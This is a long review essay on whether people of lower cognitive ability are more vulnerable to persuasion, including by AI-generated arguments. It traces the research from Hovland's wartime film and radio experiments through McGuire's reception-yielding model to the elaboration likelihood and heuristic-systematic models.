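# Cognitive ability, mental shortcuts and vulnerability to AI-generated argument

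## The claim, its parts and its terms

Susceptibility to persuasion is how much a person's opinions change in response to argument. Psychologists have studied it since the 1930s, and one of their oldest questions is whether people who score lower on intelligence tests are easier to persuade. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question topical again. They can argue with anyone for as long as that person wants, and in several recent experiments they changed more minds than human persuaders did.

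Most people cannot check most of the arguments they come across. A reader without medical training will usually judge a claim about a drug by something easier, such as the writer's title, a confident tone, how smoothly the text reads or how many people seem to agree. Psychologists call such a feature a cue, and they call the mental shortcut it triggers ("experts are usually right") a heuristic. Language models can easily produce prose that sounds fluent and expert whether or not the underlying argument is any good, so the people who rely most on cues would seem to be the most vulnerable to it.

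Part of the claim is already taught in an online psychology course. Lumen Learning's page *Attitudes and Persuasion* states that less intelligent people are easier to persuade, probably because they are less able to evaluate arguments critically.

### Four links

Spelled out in full, the claim is a chain:

1. People of lower cognitive ability rely on cues more than other people do.
2. Relying on cues makes them easier to persuade.
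3. AI text supplies those cues better than human persuaders do.
4. So the AI advantage (the opinion change an AI produces, minus the change a human persuader produces in comparable people) is larger among people of lower ability.

Psychologists often state the first link in terms of a different trait, need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. *Yes, I Can*, a study of that trait, describes low scorers as more likely to trust the status of a source than to scrutinise the information. Need for cognition is distinct from cognitive ability, because a clever person can dislike thinking hard.

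The second link can fail because cues can make a person either more or less likely to accept an argument. Someone who relies on titles will accept an argument from a professor and ignore an equally good one from a stranger. A person also has to understand an argument before accepting it, and a weaker reader may not understand a difficult one.

As for the third, *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, gave reasons to expect machines to be less persuasive than people. Machines have no body language or first-hand experience (a model that reviews a restaurant has not eaten there), and people often distrust new technology.

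The fourth link would follow from the other three if AI text offered only cues, but it also contains facts and arguments. Jarrett (2010), in *People have an intuitive understanding of the science of persuasion*, summarizes advertising research as finding that people inclined to think things through are less swayed by superficial tricks and more persuaded by intelligent arguments. If an AI beats human persuaders mainly because it argues better, its advantage could be largest among the most able people.

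*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) sets out an older disagreement behind the claim, about why people in general change their minds. If human belief has superficial weaknesses that can be exploited whatever the content of an argument, language models may be well placed to find and exploit them. If people mostly change their minds for good reasons, more polished arguments may achieve little, or may even help true claims spread by getting people to reflect.

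### Ability and its relatives

Cognitive ability means what intelligence tests measure. Psychologists usually divide it into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up. They typically test fluid intelligence by showing people a grid of shapes with one missing and asking which shape completes it, and crystallised intelligence by asking what words mean.

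Education is years of schooling or highest qualification. Surveys nearly always record it, so researchers often use it as a proxy for ability when nobody gave a test. Topic knowledge is narrower, and researchers measure it with a quiz or, more easily, by asking people to rate their own expertise. Both correlate with ability to some extent. Callis, Gerrans and colleagues (2023), for example, report that financial literacy typically has a moderate to large association with intelligence. The association is imperfect, so an able person can still know nothing about pensions.

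Need for cognition is measured with a questionnaire, which includes statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty built the first version from 45 candidate statements. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* reports that they kept the 34 that separated university faculty from assembly line workers, and that a later 18-item version gives almost the same scores. The choice of groups is a little awkward, because faculty and assembly line workers differ in schooling as well as in their taste for hard problems.

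Even so, the scale is only weakly related to intelligence. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled the available studies of need for cognition and a near-identical trait. The correlation was 0.18 with fluid, 0.26 with crystallised and 0.23 with general intelligence, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 57 of every 100 people in the upper half for intelligence are also in the upper half for need for cognition, compared with 50 by chance.

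Analytic thinking, the tendency to check a first intuition, is harder to distinguish from cognitive ability. The usual measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. For example, if a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, how much does the hammer cost? Most people answer $30, but the correct answer is $15.

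Critics have long suspected that this is just a maths test with tempting wrong answers. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), a team that included both critics and defenders of the test, examined this suspicion with 4,407 people. Scores on eight reflection problems correlated 0.75 with scores on eight ordinary maths problems. Yet the reflection problems better predicted people's beliefs about topics such as evolution and the paranormal, and who fell for trick questions with no maths in them. The team then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, which removed a little under a quarter of the errors. The errors people fixed look like failures to check, while those that remained look more like failures of ability.

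Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022) pooled earlier studies in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* and reached the opposite conclusion. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variation in reflection scores, and there was no sign of a separate reflection factor. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Meyer and colleagues compared the test with a maths test, and we don't know how much of the surplus a full intelligence test would have explained. It seems safest to treat a finding about analytic thinking as partly a finding about ability, though nobody has settled how large that part is.

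This is not true of need for cognition, even though the Cognitive Reflection Test began as a behavioural measure of it. In a sample of 120 people, *Effects of generating versus evaluating distant analogies on subsequent relational integration* reports a correlation of 0.35 between reflection and fluid intelligence, and correlations of about zero between need for cognition and each of the two. The sample is small, but its results are consistent with the pooled figures.

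A result for one of these traits does not carry over to another, and the findings below are about need for cognition and self-rated expertise, not intelligence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue with people about physics, logic and probability. People with a higher need for cognition resisted it somewhat better. People who rated themselves as more expert did not, although they had started out with more correct answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a stock-picking task. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated themselves as less expert did move more towards the AI's advice.

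### How researchers measure persuasion

In the standard experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read a message or have a conversation, and then rate the statement again. One point on that scale is called a percentage point (pp). Other studies use a seven-point scale or count how many people switch sides.

The difference between people's answers before and after persuasion doesn't measure the effect by itself, because answers also change for other reasons, such as misreading the question the first time or guessing what the researcher wants. Studies therefore use a control group, which answers the same questions without meeting the persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, subtracted the control group's average final opinion from that of people whom an AI had tried to persuade, and found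 a difference of 9.4 percentage points in the average condition.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies comparing designs with and without the first question. The two kinds of design tended to give similar results, so asking first does not seem to make people stick to their first answer. The first question also made the estimates much more precise.

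A bigger problem for comparing groups is that people's starting positions limit how far they can move. On a 100-point scale, someone who already agrees at 95 can rise by only 5. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 15.2 percentage points among people who initially disagreed with the AI's position. If less able people happen to start further from that position, they will move further for that reason alone, and an analysis that doesn't adjust for starting position will make them look more persuadable.

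To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of persuaded group} - \text{mean of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

An effect of 5 points with a standard deviation of 25 points gives d = 0.2, which psychologists by convention call small. Dividing by the standard deviation can mislead when groups differ in spread. If more able people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the same 5-point effect gives d = 0.25, so the effect looks larger for them even though it is the same in points.

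### A worked example

The table gives two invented sets of results for an experiment with two groups of readers, one with lower cognitive ability and one with higher. Half of each group reads an AI's argument and half reads a human's. The results are in points of opinion change, after subtracting the change in the control group.

| | AI | Human | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, less able | 12 | 7 | 5 |
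| First set, more able | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Second set, less able | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Second set, more able | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the first set, less able readers are easier to persuade, whether the persuader is an AI or a human. The AI is 5 points more persuasive than the human in both groups. The largest number, 12, is for less able readers facing an AI, because the two effects add together there. The fourth link fails because the AI's advantage is no greater among less able readers.

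In the second set the AI advantage is 7 points among the less able and 4 among the more able, and the link holds. Ability is now a moderator of the AI advantage: a trait that makes an effect larger or smaller. The quantity to look at is the difference between two differences:

$$(14 - 7) - (9 - 5) = 3$$

A study without human persuaders cannot compute this. It would see only the AI column, where the less able move more in both sets.

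Even with all four cells, the number is hard to estimate precisely. Suppose individual opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the four cells are equal in size, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting the AI's average overall advantage of 5.5 points in the second set then takes roughly 415 people, while detecting the 3-point difference between the groups takes about 5,600. An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that AI out-persuades humans but much too small to show whether its advantage differs by ability. A finding of "no significant difference by ability" from such an experiment is weak evidence that there is no difference.

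### Persuadable and vulnerable

None of these measures distinguishes a good change of mind from a bad one. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI talks people out of conspiracy theories. The people whose beliefs changed most in those conversations were the most persuadable, and they also gained the most. People are vulnerable, rather than just persuadable, if they move towards false claims or towards choices that harm them.

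A lower average movement therefore doesn't prove that a reader is safer. A reader might move 10 points towards true claims and 10 towards false ones. Training that cuts both figures to 4 makes this reader more stubborn, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A reader who moves 10 points towards true claims and 2 towards false ones is much better at telling them apart, despite being more persuadable on average than the reader who had the training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tested a training exercise against AI persuasion, similarly calls for discernment as well as resistance.

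Another way to draw the line is by method. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases and heuristics or misrepresents information. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm. In another of their examples, someone is persuaded by sound reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to it.

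Some questions have no right answer. Rahman and colleagues used one in their experiment, asking people to rank three drug-company stocks that were about equally defensible as investments. If someone reranks them after talking to an AI, nobody can say whether the new ranking is better or worse. Many political questions are like this too. An experiment on such questions can show who is persuadable, but researchers need some further standard to judge who is vulnerable.

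## Intelligence and persuasion: the evidence from the 1930s to 1992

In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists who studied opinions mostly wanted to know who held which ones. According to Cohen's *The Communication* (1964), they compared how different groups felt about matters such as the Spanish Civil War, and used questionnaires to see whether a lecture, pamphlet or film had any effect. They showed little interest in why some people changed their minds and others didn't.

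During the Second World War, the US Army made films to explain the war to its soldiers, and the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues ran controlled experiments to see whether the films worked. The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the publication of the results, summarized them in June 1949. The films taught soldiers a good many facts, changed their opinions less, and barely affected their motivation. Of the background characteristics the team examined, only intellectual ability was consistently and closely related to a film's effects. The team measured it by scores on the Army General Classification Test or by years of schooling.

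Men of higher ability learned much more from the films. Their opinions changed more than other men's on some questions and less on others. They changed more towards opinions that had already been more common among them than among other men before the film. Hovland's team concluded that viewers have to accept what a film says, as well as learn it, for their opinions to change.

### One side or both

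The best-known of the wartime experiments tested whether a persuader should mention the other side's arguments. In early 1945 the Army worried that its soldiers expected the war to end soon. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield prepared two versions of a radio talk, both arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version took fifteen minutes and gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The two-sided version added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the report.

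Soldiers from eight training companies first filled in what they took to be a general War Department survey. The following week, one platoon from each company heard the one-sided talk, another heard the two-sided talk, and a third heard neither. 625 men answered both times. The researchers took the percentage of men who lengthened their estimate of the war by at least half a year, subtracted the percentage who shortened it by as much, and then subtracted the same net figure for the men who heard neither talk.

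| Net effect, in percentage points | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school, all | 46 | 31 |
| – expected a short war | 44 | 51 |
| – expected a long war | 64 | −3 |
| Finished high school, all | 35 | 49 |
| – expected a short war | 30 | 44 |
| – expected a long war | 39 | 54 |

Men with less schooling were not easier to persuade overall. The two talks had an average effect of about 39 points on men who hadn't finished high school and 42 on those who had. The one-sided talk moved the less schooled men 11 points more than the graduates, but the two-sided talk moved them 18 points less.

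The subgroup results in the table cast doubt on the usual lesson from this experiment, that one-sided arguments work better on less educated people. Among less schooled men who expected a short war, and so disagreed with the talk, the two-sided version did slightly better. The one-sided version's advantage comes entirely from less schooled men who already agreed with the talk that the war would be long. Only about one man in four expected a long war, so this comparison involves roughly 27 men per talk. Hovland and colleagues put the odds of such a large gap arising by chance at less than one in 100, but it was the most extreme of four comparisons, and the most extreme of several results usually looks stronger than it should.

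Hovland and colleagues thought the gap especially likely if these men had never considered the American advantages before. In that case, if the gap is real, the longer talk would have given them new reasons to doubt what they already believed. That would make them responsive to evidence rather than gullible.

Among the men who expected a short war, there is a stronger hint that the less schooled were easier to persuade. They moved 14 points further than the graduates after the one-sided talk and 7 points further after the two-sided one. But each figure is based on fewer than 80 men, so the differences could easily be chance.

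The experiment also measured schooling, not intelligence, although the Social Science Research Council described its results as differences in "intellectual ability". People with more schooling tend to know more, and knowledge seems to have mattered. Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. After the two-sided talk, 23% of the men pointed this out, compared with 13% after the one-sided talk, and the difference was larger among better-educated men. Among men who expected a short war, the two-sided talk beat the one-sided talk by 16 points if they weren't counting on much Soviet help, but by only 7 points if they were. The two-sided talk appeared to cover everything, but it lost some of its force with the men most likely to notice the omission.

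Forty years later, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) argued in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who can recall little about a topic may find it hard to examine an argument critically, so they are likely to judge it by cues such as who is speaking. This resembles the first link in the chain, with knowledge in place of ability.

### Why the Yale group found no simple relation

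Hovland continued this work at Yale after the war. In *Communication and Persuasion* (1953), he, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley suggested that intelligence makes people easier to persuade with sound reasoning, because it helps them follow an argument to its conclusion, but harder to persuade with unsupported generalities, because it helps them spot a bad argument. If so, there is no reason to expect a consistent relation between intelligence and opinion change across studies that use arguments of different quality.

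Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, divided persuasion into attention, comprehension and acceptance, and admitted that researchers knew much less about acceptance than about the other two. An experiment by Hovland and Walter Weiss (also reprinted in Schramm) had already shown that people can understand a message equally well and still differ in whether they accept it. Yale undergraduates read articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. They learned about as much in both cases, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly with a trusted source and 81.5% with a distrusted one. But a net 23% changed their opinion in the article's direction when they trusted the source, against 6.6% when they didn't. These results from Yale students show that responding to cues is not confined to people of low ability.

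Janis and Hovland also wanted to know whether some people are easy to persuade in general, whatever the topic, the speaker or the medium. They imagined a set of equations, one for each kind of message, that would predict a person's opinion change from their traits:

$$\text{opinion change} = w_1 \times \text{trait}_1 + w_2 \times \text{trait}_2 + \dots$$

A trait that makes people persuadable in general would have a sizeable weight in every equation, not only in those for certain messages. In the wartime evidence, the weight for ability was positive for some opinions and negative for others, so ability fails this test. Any claim that less able people are easier to persuade therefore has to specify the kind of message.

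### McGuire's model

William McGuire, another psychologist who had worked with Hovland, expressed the two opposite effects as a formula in the late 1960s. Before a message can change someone's mind, the person has to take it in, which McGuire called reception. The person then has to accept it, which he called yielding. So

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding})$$

where the second probability applies to people who have taken the message in. McGuire assumed that reception rises with intelligence, because more intelligent people understand more of what they hear. He assumed that yielding falls with it, because they are better at thinking of objections and more confident in their own views.

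The table uses invented numbers for three groups of people, first with a difficult message and then with an easy one.

| Ability | Yielding | Reception, difficult message | Change, difficult message | Reception, easy message | Change, easy message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

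The middle group is the easiest to persuade with the difficult message. Many people in the low group would have accepted the argument if they had understood it, while most people in the high group understood it and rejected it. Between the low and middle groups, reception doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and yielding falls by less than half, from 0.8 to 0.5, so their product rises. Between the middle and high groups, reception rises by only half, to 0.9, and yielding falls by 60%, to 0.2, so the product falls.

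A curve like this would also produce contradictory findings from studies that looked at only part of it, even if the researchers made no mistakes. For the difficult message, a researcher who compared the low and middle groups would conclude that more able people are easier to persuade (0.30 against 0.24). Another who compared the middle and high groups, perhaps because all the participants were students, would conclude the opposite (0.18 against 0.30).

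Nearly everyone understands the easy message, so reception hardly differs between the groups. Differences in persuasion then depend almost entirely on yielding, and the low group becomes by far the easiest to persuade.

This suggests one way AI could have a special advantage with less able people. Suppose a human persuader delivers the difficult version of an argument, and a language model delivers the same argument in a form anyone can follow. The AI advantage would then be 0.48 in the low group, about 0.18 in the middle group and 0.02 in the high group. A persuader who makes hard arguments easy to follow would thus move the peak towards less able people. This inference from McGuire's model uses made-up numbers and holds only if the model's assumptions do.

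Another of the wartime studies provides some support for the part about reception. Hovland's team tried a technique that got soldiers to learn more actively from a film. According to the Social Science Research Council, it made practically no difference to intelligent, motivated men learning easy material, and it helped most when the men were less intelligent and unmotivated and the material was difficult. This matches the reception columns, where the low group has the most to gain. However, the researchers measured learning rather than agreement.

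Other experiments came closer to testing persuasion by varying whether the speaker stated the conclusion. As Cohen recounts, Hovland and Wallace Mandell had listeners hear an argument about currency devaluation. More than twice as many changed their opinion in the intended direction when the speaker stated the conclusion as when listeners had to work it out. In a later study by Donald Thistlethwaite and colleagues, on the topic of the Korean War, stating the conclusion changed the opinions of less intelligent listeners more than those of more intelligent ones.

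Later research generally failed to confirm the inference, even though this evidence for it looks good. In one set of experiments, stating the conclusion helped people understand the message but didn't affect whether they agreed with it. The critics who ran those experiments suspected that the earlier positive result came from questions that tested listeners' understanding more than their beliefs. Cohen gives another explanation, that listeners needed less help with the Korean War because the press had already gone over the arguments, whereas few people understood devaluation. He still thought that stating the conclusion works better when the audience is less intelligent and the argument is complicated and unfamiliar. If he was right, making an argument easier matters mainly when people would otherwise not understand it.

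The assumption about yielding is less secure. In McGuire's version, people of higher ability yield less, which makes sense for a weak argument. The Yale group expected them to yield more to a strong one. Suppose that all three groups in the table had a 0.5 chance of yielding. The difficult message would then persuade 15% of the low group, 30% of the middle group and 45% of the high group. An easy version would persuade 45%, 48% and 50%. The low group would still gain the most from the easier version, but it would no longer be the easiest to persuade. Simplifying a bad argument might also make its flaws more obvious, in which case yielding would fall as reception rose.

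The political scientist John Zaller used similar reasoning in 1992 to explain how public opinion changes, with political awareness in place of intelligence. Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) quote his view that people can reject an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to see the conflict. The quoted passage is about information, although they present it as a point about cognitive abilities. A very intelligent person who never follows politics could easily miss the conflict.

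### The 1992 meta-analysis

Textbooks often simplify the relationship between intelligence and persuasion. The Lumen Learning course and an online textbook from eCampusOntario both tell students that less intelligent people are easier to persuade. The eCampusOntario textbook's source is *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability*, a 1992 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood.

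The textbook reports that, in the same meta-analysis, people with moderate self-esteem were easier to persuade than those with low or high self-esteem. For intelligence, it reports a difference in one direction only. That doesn't test McGuire's main prediction that people of middling ability are the easiest to persuade when a message is difficult. Detecting that pattern requires results for at least three levels of ability, and a comparison between a lower and a higher group has only two. The finding doesn't refute the model either, because the invented numbers for the difficult message also give a lower figure for the high group (0.18) than for the low group (0.24).

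We also can't infer much about the size of the difference from its direction. In McGuire's model, the size depends on the message. The low group's chance of changing exceeds the high group's by 0.06 with the difficult message and by 0.52 with the easy one.

A message with no argument in it may be the easiest to understand. People can conform after learning only what others answered, without hearing any reasons. Anyone can understand that most people in the room chose answer B, so reception is close to 1 for everybody and only yielding should matter. The model therefore predicts that less able people will conform more. This wouldn't necessarily be a weakness, because when a task is hard and has a right answer, less able people have more reason to doubt their own answer, and copying the majority may improve their score.

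Rhodes and Wood could pool only existing studies, and studies with small groups often miss small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.2, a study needs nearly 400 people in each of two groups. With 80 in each, slightly more than in the wartime comparisons of men who expected a short war, it would miss the effect about three times in four. Any significant difference it found in the right direction would overestimate the effect by more than half.

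More than thirty years later, nobody seems to have published a newer meta-analysis of measured intelligence and persuasion, or a large replication of the early studies. A replication would be easier now, because online persuasion experiments routinely recruit thousands of people. Researchers would mainly need to add an intelligence test and use both easy and difficult versions of the same argument.

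## Expertise cues and careful thinking: the models of the 1980s and their tests

McGuire's model leaves out people who accept a conclusion without following the argument for it. In the invented example of a difficult message, 70% of the low-ability group didn't take in the argument, and under the model, all of them count as unpersuaded. Some of them might have agreed anyway because the speaker was a professor.

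Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, allowed for such people by separating two kinds of yielding: accepting a speaker's arguments, and accepting only the conclusion. That suggests adding a term to McGuire's formula:

$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{reception}) \times P(\text{yielding}) + [1 - P(\text{reception})] \times P(\text{accepting on a cue})$$

The formula shows how much a cue could matter, although Chaiken didn't write it in this form. Suppose half of the people who can't follow the difficult message accept it on an expert's word. The share who change their minds then rises from 24% to 59% in the low group, from 30% to 50% in the middle group and from 18% to 23% in the high group. The low group becomes the easiest to persuade, even though most of its members don't understand the message.

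Two theories from around 1980 describe when people behave like this. One is by Chaiken and the other is by Petty and Cacioppo, who also developed the need for cognition scale. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) wrote that the two theories had inspired most research on persuasion by the late 1990s, but they thought both were mistaken.

### The elaboration likelihood model

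In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out to explain why nearly every variable that researchers had studied increased persuasion in some situations, reduced it in others and sometimes had no effect. Even expert sources occasionally made a message less persuasive. They proposed that a variable's effect depends on elaboration, meaning how much the audience thinks about the arguments.

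In their model, people want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message they meet. Whether they examine a particular one depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the topic affects them personally or when they are high in need for cognition. They are more able when the message is clear, when they already know something about the topic and when nothing distracts them.

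Someone with both motivation and ability takes the "central route". They compare the arguments with what they know, and their opinion moves towards the message if their thoughts about it are mostly favourable, or away from it if mostly unfavourable. Someone who lacks either motivation or ability takes the "peripheral route". A cue, such as an expert's name or a long list of reasons, can shift their opinion without them assessing the arguments. If there is no cue, they keep their original opinion.

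Petty and Cacioppo compare the two routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who has studied relates each question to the subject. One who hasn't may reason that "a" is rarely the right answer, or that "c" has come up twice already. The unprepared student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the question.

The two routes are the ends of a scale, so as motivation or ability falls, people gradually rely more on cues and less on arguments. Petty and Cacioppo also expected opinions formed through the central route to last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better.

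People can think hard about a message and still be biased. A couple choosing a mortgage have no stake in which bank is best, so they can weigh the offers impartially. Parents asking whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard but favour one answer.

### Chaiken's heuristics

Chaiken's theory, later called the heuristic-systematic model, starts from a similar contrast. People learn heuristics from experience, including the one about experts and the rule that "people generally agree with people they like". Applying a rule takes less effort than examining an argument, but it is less reliable. People who depend on rules sometimes accept conclusions they would have rejected on inspection, or reject ones they would have accepted. Chaiken expected people to make the extra effort when being right matters enough.

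In Chaiken's first experiment, students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for dividing the academic year into three terms. Students who expected to discuss his topic at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and his likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else were persuaded more when he was likable, regardless of how many arguments he gave. When a researcher phoned about ten days later, opinion changes that came from the arguments had lasted better than those that came from liking the administrator.

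The two models differ most on whether cues and arguments compete. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, one gains influence as the other loses it. In later versions of Chaiken's model, which Kruglanski and Thompson summarize, people can use both at once. A cue may then add to the effect of the arguments or be outweighed by them. It may also change how people judge the arguments, so that the same argument seems better when it comes from an expert. Caring about a topic can even make people look harder for cues.

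In Chaiken's model, a person must also have learned the rule, think of it at the time and consider it reliable in order to use it. This complicates the idea that less able people rely more on cues, because some cues, such as the name of a leading medical journal, take knowledge to recognise.

### The 1981 experiment

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied personal relevance, argument strength and source expertise in a single experiment. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that they would be rating recordings for possible broadcast on campus radio. Each student heard a recording that argued for a new requirement that final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating.

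Half of the students read that the changes would come the following year, in time to affect them, and half read that they would come in ten years. Half believed that the recording drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and the others believed that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The same man read every version. Half of the students heard eight strong arguments, which offered evidence such as a recovery in test scores at universities with the exam. The other half heard eight weak arguments, which relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic post.

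The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A control group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Exam next year, high school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Exam in ten years, high school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

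When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments scored 1.1 higher than weak ones on average, and the Commission scored only 0.1 higher than the school class. When it wouldn't affect them, the difference between the Commission and the class grew to 0.7, and the difference between strong and weak arguments shrank to 0.3. The 0.1 and 0.3 differences were not statistically significant.

The students with nothing at stake recalled about as many arguments as the others did, and the number of arguments a student recalled was almost unrelated to how far the student agreed. So these students apparently took the arguments in but didn't weigh them, and the difference doesn't seem to come from reception in McGuire's sense.

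Relying on the source also did not make students easier to persuade overall. The average attitude across the four versions of the recording was 0.07 when the exam was a year away and −0.03 when it was ten years away. Students the exam would not affect were much more persuaded by the Commission's weak arguments (0.25, against −0.38 among students it would affect) and much less persuaded by the school class's strong ones (−0.12 against 0.61). This is direct evidence against a simple version of the second link, in which relying on cues makes people more persuadable whatever the message.

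Distrust also accounts for part of the source's effect. Among students who heard weak arguments about the distant exam, those who heard them from the Commission scored 0.43 above the control group and those who heard them from the school class scored 0.46 below it, but neither difference was significant. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam they would have to take differed significantly from the control group. The experiment shows that a trusted source is more persuasive than a distrusted one among people with little at stake. It gives weaker evidence that a trusted source persuades people who would otherwise be unmoved.

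The key result for expertise barely reached significance, with only about 18 students in each group. However, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, using magazine advertisements with sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The choice of endorser mattered more when students had little involvement with the product, and argument strength mattered more when they were highly involved.

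Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled the research on involvement. In studies that varied whether a proposal would affect the audience's own goals, as the exam experiment did, people with more at stake were more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones, though the result for weak arguments was somewhat inconsistent. This inconsistency is a problem for the idea that careful thinking protects people, because that protection would consist of resisting weak arguments.

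Johnson and Eagly also found that when a topic touched people's values, those who cared more about it were less persuaded. Exam rules are unlikely to touch students' values, whereas abortion and pollution control often do, so results from the exam studies may not carry over to many political arguments.

### What counts as a strong argument

Petty and Cacioppo tested a pool of arguments beforehand and called an argument strong if it mostly produced favourable thoughts, rather than judging it by the standards of logic. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) repeats O'Keefe's objection that if careful listeners had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers could have concluded that the arguments weren't strong after all, instead of giving up the model.

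An experiment in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* suggests that the two sets of arguments differed in how desirable the promised results were, as well as in how well they supported the conclusion. A student might therefore favour the exam because it would bring something attractive, without having judged the reasoning.

The most important limitation for the question of who is vulnerable is that a strong argument need not be true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can construct strong arguments "even if that requires fabricating information". A listener who thinks carefully about an invented statistic but cannot check it may well be more persuaded than one who ignores it. The experiments show that people with more at stake respond more to the content of a message, but not that they end up with more accurate beliefs.

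### Counting the arguments

Petty and colleagues thought the number of arguments in Chaiken's experiment may have been just another cue, because a student can notice that there are six arguments rather than two without thinking about any of them. So they used eight arguments in every recording in their own experiment.

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo directly tested the effect of the number of arguments by comparing messages with three and nine. Wood and colleagues report that people who appeared to be relying on heuristics agreed more with the messages that had nine. They suggest that such people have learned to treat length as a sign of strength, because good cases do tend to be longer and more detailed. People usually have to examine the content carefully to notice that the arguments are bad.

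Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the same idea with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker worried about tar might study the reasons, while a teenager who doesn't smoke might briefly warm to the brand just because there are so many.

The elaboration likelihood model implies that careful readers respond to the quality of extra arguments, not just their number. Six more good arguments should make the case more convincing to them, while six more bad ones mainly give them more to object to. If a long message persuades better than a short one, the extra arguments may therefore have impressed people by their number or convinced them by their content.

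### Need for cognition and ability

In the model, people high in need for cognition should need less reason to examine an argument. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a test of this by Howard (1997), which used familiar sayings. "Don't put all your eggs in one basket" was more persuasive than "don't risk everything on a single venture," and the difference was larger among people low in need for cognition than among people high in it. The two sentences give the same advice at about the same length, so the extra persuasion must come from the wording or its familiarity. People who were distracted or cared little about the topic also responded more to the familiar version.

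Cacioppo, Petty and two colleagues also studied the 1984 US presidential election. Attitudes to the candidates predicted voting better among people high in need for cognition. This fits the idea that opinions are firmer when people have thought about them, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't vary what voters heard. Interest in politics could also explain some of the difference.

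Schweitzer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.23 between need for cognition and intelligence, so we could infer little about intelligence from even clear results for need for cognition. Suppose an expert's name increases persuasion by 5 points more for people one standard deviation lower in need for cognition. If intelligence mattered only through need for cognition, the name would increase persuasion by just over 1 point more for people one standard deviation lower in intelligence (0.23 × 5).

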